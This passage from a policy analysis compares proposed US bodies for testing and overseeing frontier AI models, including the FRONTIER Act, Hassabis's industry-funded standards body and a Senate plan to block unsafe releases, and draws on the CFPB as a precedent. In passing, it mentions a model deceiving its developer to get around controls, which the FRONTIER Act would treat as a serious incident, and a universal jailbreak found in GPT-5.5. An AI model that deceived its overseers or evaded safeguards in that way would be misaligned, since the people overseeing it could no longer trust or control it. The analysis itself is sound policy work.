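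The bill would also write a dual mandate into law. The centre would have to measure AI risks and support "continued leadership in the United States" in AI, and the text does not rank these duties. Its director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Testing would stay voluntary, and the centre could neither make rules nor enforce them.

One clause bars every level of government from using information that a company shares with the centre as a basis for regulating that company's related activity. This should make companies more willing to share, but it could also leave the centre knowing about a serious danger that no regulator is allowed to act on. A better feature lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so a commerce secretary could not keep a warning from the president's advisers.

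### A power to block releases

In June, Anthropic proposed that the government test advanced models much as it tests aircraft, and have the power to stop a release. By September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a similar power in the Senate. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, and federal law would override state AI laws.

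The senators had not agreed on who would run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled. President Trump was another obstacle. He saw no role for Congress, although Thune thought guardrails for the most advanced models made sense, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026).

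A right to sue protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also put uneven pressure on officials. Officials who block a model face a lawsuit from a wealthy company, while a wrong approval may be impossible to challenge in court until someone can show that it has already harmed them. The agency would therefore have a reason to approve doubtful models even if it had no duty to promote AI.

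### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan in July for a body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. In Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the federal government supervises the body and AI companies provide most of the money. Independent technical experts and people from the open-source community sit on its board. The plan would work in stages:

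1. The body sets benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", and updates them as models improve.
2. Developers voluntarily hand over these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
4. If the danger is serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

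Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers cannot train models to pass them. The plan encourages developers to publish technical details of their models but does not require the body to publish its results.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. According to Claims Journal, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal in July. The plan may have changed by September, when *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, by the law professor Gadinis (2026), described a body that would report to a Treasury official. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but that the effort then stalled.

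The choice of supervisor matters legally because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them (Fortune, 2026). That power concerns securities, so a compulsory test for AI models would need a new law, though an executive order could probably set up the voluntary stage. Courts have stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC reviews the decision, and a private body that banned a company's main product would face the same objection.

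Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but not their use as a substitute for public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. It proposes that neutral funders pay for the standards that define "safe" and that companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep companies from influencing the standards through funding, but they would still supply much of the expertise.

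### Security officials, a new department and existing regulators

Trump's June order already puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the government's voluntary cyber tests. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* also lists NIST among the agencies involved.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants a stronger emergency power. His bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would help only after a model was in use, and it would not shut down copies that people had already downloaded.

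The most far-reaching proposal is a September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported that month in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators had no timetable for voting on this bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill or Kennedy's kill switch bill. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

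Leaving AI oversight to existing regulators requires no new body, and British ministers have long preferred this approach for most AI systems. An aviation regulator understands aircraft better than an AI office would, and it can keep an unsafe product out of the air. But it can't stop the release of a general-purpose model, and no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that helps people make weapons.

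### Licensed outside evaluators

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte's June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), combined rules for developers with a section on the Commerce centre.

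The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. This official would write rules, receive reports of serious incidents, and license independent verification organisations to assess developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The official would have 180 days to write the main rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Serious incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

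This plan separates the evaluators from the government's promotional work, but the authority that licenses them would answer to the same secretary as NIST. Evaluators would also depend on developers for business if developers choose and pay them, as companies do with financial auditors.

Gadinis proposes moving AI safety standards outside government, because the president can now dismiss the head of almost any agency. The proposal is modeled on international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in 1973, and an independent board with full-time, salaried members replaced it in 2001. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

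American auditing is a less encouraging precedent for private oversight. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress decided that auditors could not supervise themselves and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss the board's members at will, and in 2025 the board's chair resigned at the SEC chairman's request. A private board relies on a public agency to make companies obey it, so the president can still influence the board through that agency.

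Companies have started to give outsiders access even though no law requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can redact narrow parts of their reports but cannot veto them. In a review published that month, METR called an Anthropic risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Outside evaluators can therefore be candid, but no law stops Anthropic from ending their access.

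### What the theory predicts for each plan

The plans differ as follows:

| Plan | Host | Who pays | Can it stop a release? | Must it publish? | Who can change it without a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's centre | NIST | Congress | No | No | Commerce secretary |
| Senate plan to block models | Disputed | Not settled | Yes, subject to appeal | Not settled | Head of the chosen agency, under the president |
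| Hassabis's standards body | Private body under federal supervision | Mostly developers | Later, in the US market | No | Its board and its supervisor |
| Treasury plan | SEC or a Treasury official | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The president, if an executive order creates it |
| June 2026 order | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Taxpayers | No | No | The president |
| Sanders and Casar | New department | Taxpayers | Yes, through a ban | General information law applies | Head of the department, within the ban |
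| Existing regulators | One per sector | Varies | Only products in their sector | Varies | Each regulator, within its statute |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, with private evaluators | Probably developers | Not among the under secretary's main tasks | Depends on the rules | The under secretary, through new rules |

Mahoney and Thelen's grid turns these answers into predictions about the safety work under each plan:

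| Plan | Veto possibilities | Discretion | Predicted mode | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's centre | Weak, because the secretary sets priorities | Wide | Conversion | Comparisons with China replace safety tests |
| Senate plan to block models | Weak, because the president can replace the head | Wide | Conversion | Officials interpret "unsafe" more narrowly |
| Hassabis's standards body | Strong, if the board and supervisor must both agree | Wide | Drift | Tests fall behind the models |
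| Treasury plan | Weak, if it rests on an order | Wide | Conversion | The White House gives the body new aims |
| June 2026 order | Weak | Wide | Conversion | Secret criteria change without outsiders knowing |
| Sanders and Casar | Strong, because Congress must repeal the ban | Narrow, if the law defines what it bans | Layering | Congress adds exemptions |
| Existing regulators | Strong, because each has its own statute | Wide | Drift | General-purpose models fall between sectors |
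| FRONTIER Act | Fairly strong, because new rules need public comment and can face lawsuits | Wide | Drift | Minimum requirements become outdated |

These scores are judgments, and the European delays showed that people with vetoes may not use them. But the table suggests that protecting a safety body from the president solves only part of the problem. Where change is difficult, someone must also have a duty to update the tests. Hassabis suggests quarterly updates at first, which any of the other plans could adopt.

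Obernolte's bill has an extra weakness because its section on the centre expires after five years. An agency's opponents normally have to get a repeal through Congress, but with an expiry date they only have to block the renewal. The vetoes that usually protect an agency would then help its opponents.

### Arguments for separation

Supporters of separation argue that when an agency has only one duty, its staff know which goal takes priority. Carrigan's statistics give this some support, particularly the later finding that agencies do worse when they must both support and restrain the same firms. NIST would be in that position under Obernolte's bill. But the NRC kept many of the AEC's habits after the split, so a new agency that hired mainly from NIST or the AI companies might not change much at first.

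Credibility is the better argument for separating AI safety oversight from promotion. Few people can repeat a test of a dangerous model, so most must decide whether to trust the tester. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Europe and Asia to resist an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They would have similar doubts about a Commerce office that also promotes American models. Even a true finding about a Chinese model is less useful if buyers suspect that the office would have hidden the same finding about an American one.

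A safety tester inside a department that promotes technology can still earn trust. Gadinis notes that the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general way around the model's safeguards) and published the result. The institute was then part of a department responsible for growth. Its record is good evidence that a tester can be candid without being separate from such a department, although no law requires ministers to keep allowing that candour.

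### Arguments for keeping the work together

Few people can test advanced models well, and every new oversight body would compete to hire them. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each model needs ten testers for 20 working days. At 220 working days a year, one agency could do all the tests with about 27 people. If three agencies each ran every test, they would need more than 80 in total. This favors having one testing laboratory, but it does not have to belong to a body that promotes AI.

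The argument about access is that companies show more to an oversight body housed in a friendly agency. This has some force while testing is voluntary, since developers gave NIST models without safeguards, which they might have withheld from a regulator. Friendliness would matter much less if the agency had a legal right to test models, as the European Commission does. Companies might still hide problems from an agency that can punish them, so officials would need ways to check what they receive.

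Supporters of co-location also argue that a large department protects a small safety office from its opponents. Politicians can close a standalone safety body without losing any other work they value.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a test of this last argument. Before 2010, several agencies protected borrowers, including bank regulators whose main job was to keep banks sound. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to ban unfair mortgage practices, but the Fed did not use it broadly until July 2008, after the mortgage market had collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved most of the work of protecting borrowers to the new CFPB.

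To protect the CFPB, Congress funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of by annual vote and let the president dismiss its director only for cause. By its own count, the bureau had won about $20 billion in relief for consumers by the end of 2024. This is a much stronger record on consumer protection than the bank regulators had before the crisis, although the new law also gave the CFPB more powers.

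The protections for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) failed one after another. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. Trump did so in February 2025, and the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve. In April the CFPB tried to lay off about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. In July Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half.

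Courts slowed the process. A federal judge blocked the mass layoffs because they would have left the CFPB with too few people to perform its legal duties. The administration argued in November that the Federal Reserve had no profits to fund the bureau with, but the judge rejected this, and Vought requested money in January 2026. Of the four modes, drift is the closest to the stop-work order, since officials neglected rules that stayed in force, but it is still a poor fit because they did so suddenly and on purpose.

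Being a separate agency probably made the CFPB easier to disable. One director could halt its work without disturbing bank supervision, which the financial industry needs. If consumer protection had stayed at the Federal Reserve, whose governors still have secure jobs, Vought could not have ordered the work to stop. But the Fed had neglected the same duty for fourteen years, so its consumer protection office would have survived while doing little for borrowers.

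Placing a safety office inside a larger department does not reliably protect it. In 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to most of the staff of its institute for workplace safety research, though it later reversed many of them. CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, lost a third of its staff. A host department helps when it is hard to attack and wants the safety work to continue, and the Commerce Department meets neither condition.

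### Safeguards that work in any host

Fixed funding would help an AI safety body wherever it sits, but the CFPB shows that the payments should not depend on a request from the body's director. Congress could order the Treasury to collect a levy from developers and pass the money to the body automatically. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million, five times the US centre's 2026 budget. The funding would grow with the industry, which would reduce the risk of drift. Because the law would set the rate, a developer that disliked a finding could not threaten to pay less.

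A duty to publish would make absorption easier to detect. Congress could require a report on every evaluated model within, say, 90 days of the model's release. Security officials could remove dangerous details from the report but not hide that the evaluation took place. Obernolte's bill would have to change, because it lets the director withhold any evaluation and requires a company's consent before the centre discloses information from that company.

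Incidents need an investigator who did not write the rules or run the tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to the under secretary, who might then have to admit that the department's own requirements had failed. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, but an investigation needs more than the company's own report. An independent board like the NTSB could question the company's staff and publish what caused the incident, without the power to license or punish. It would need few permanent employees if it could borrow experts from companies that had no part in the incident.

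Limits on dismissing leaders are now the weakest safeguard, since *Trump v. Slaughter* probably rules out strong protection for officials who make binding decisions. Requiring the president to explain a dismissal also offers little protection. The law requires 30 days' notice and reasons before a president removes an inspector general, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Publication deadlines and automatic funding are harder to evade because they would still apply under a new director.

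### Where the older cases fit AI poorly

AI changes much faster than reactors or aircraft. The UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continues, the length will grow by a factor of about 2.3 during the 180 days the FRONTIER Act allows for writing its first rules. Companies also change models after release, so a certificate based on one version may be weak evidence about the safety of the version people use a few months later.

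FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. If five of them funded a standards body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. FINRA can expel a small broker without endangering itself, but an AI standards body would hesitate to punish a company that supplies so much of its money and expertise. Competitors that meet to set standards or agree to slow development may also break competition law unless Congress exempts them.

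In the 1950s companies had to learn about reactors from the AEC, which controlled most of the knowledge, but with AI the government has to learn from the companies. The FAA also relies on manufacturers' employees, but it has certified aircraft for decades and can compare a new design with many earlier ones. AI testers have no comparable record of past failures, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that testing advanced models is not yet a settled science.

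Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI testers than for FINRA's examiners, because AI testers may discover how to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. Security agencies therefore have a legitimate reason to be involved, but officials could cite the same risks to hide findings that are merely embarrassing.

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft after a crash. A power to block releases would therefore matter most for open-weight models, and many of the best come from Chinese companies outside American control. Hassabis would apply the tests to models from any country. This could keep American businesses from offering a dangerous foreign model but could not prevent its release abroad. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed the success of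 the Chinese model Kimi K3 partly on American demands for government approval. A regulator that delayed American models would face this complaint every time a Chinese rival caught up, even if it had no duty to promote the industry.
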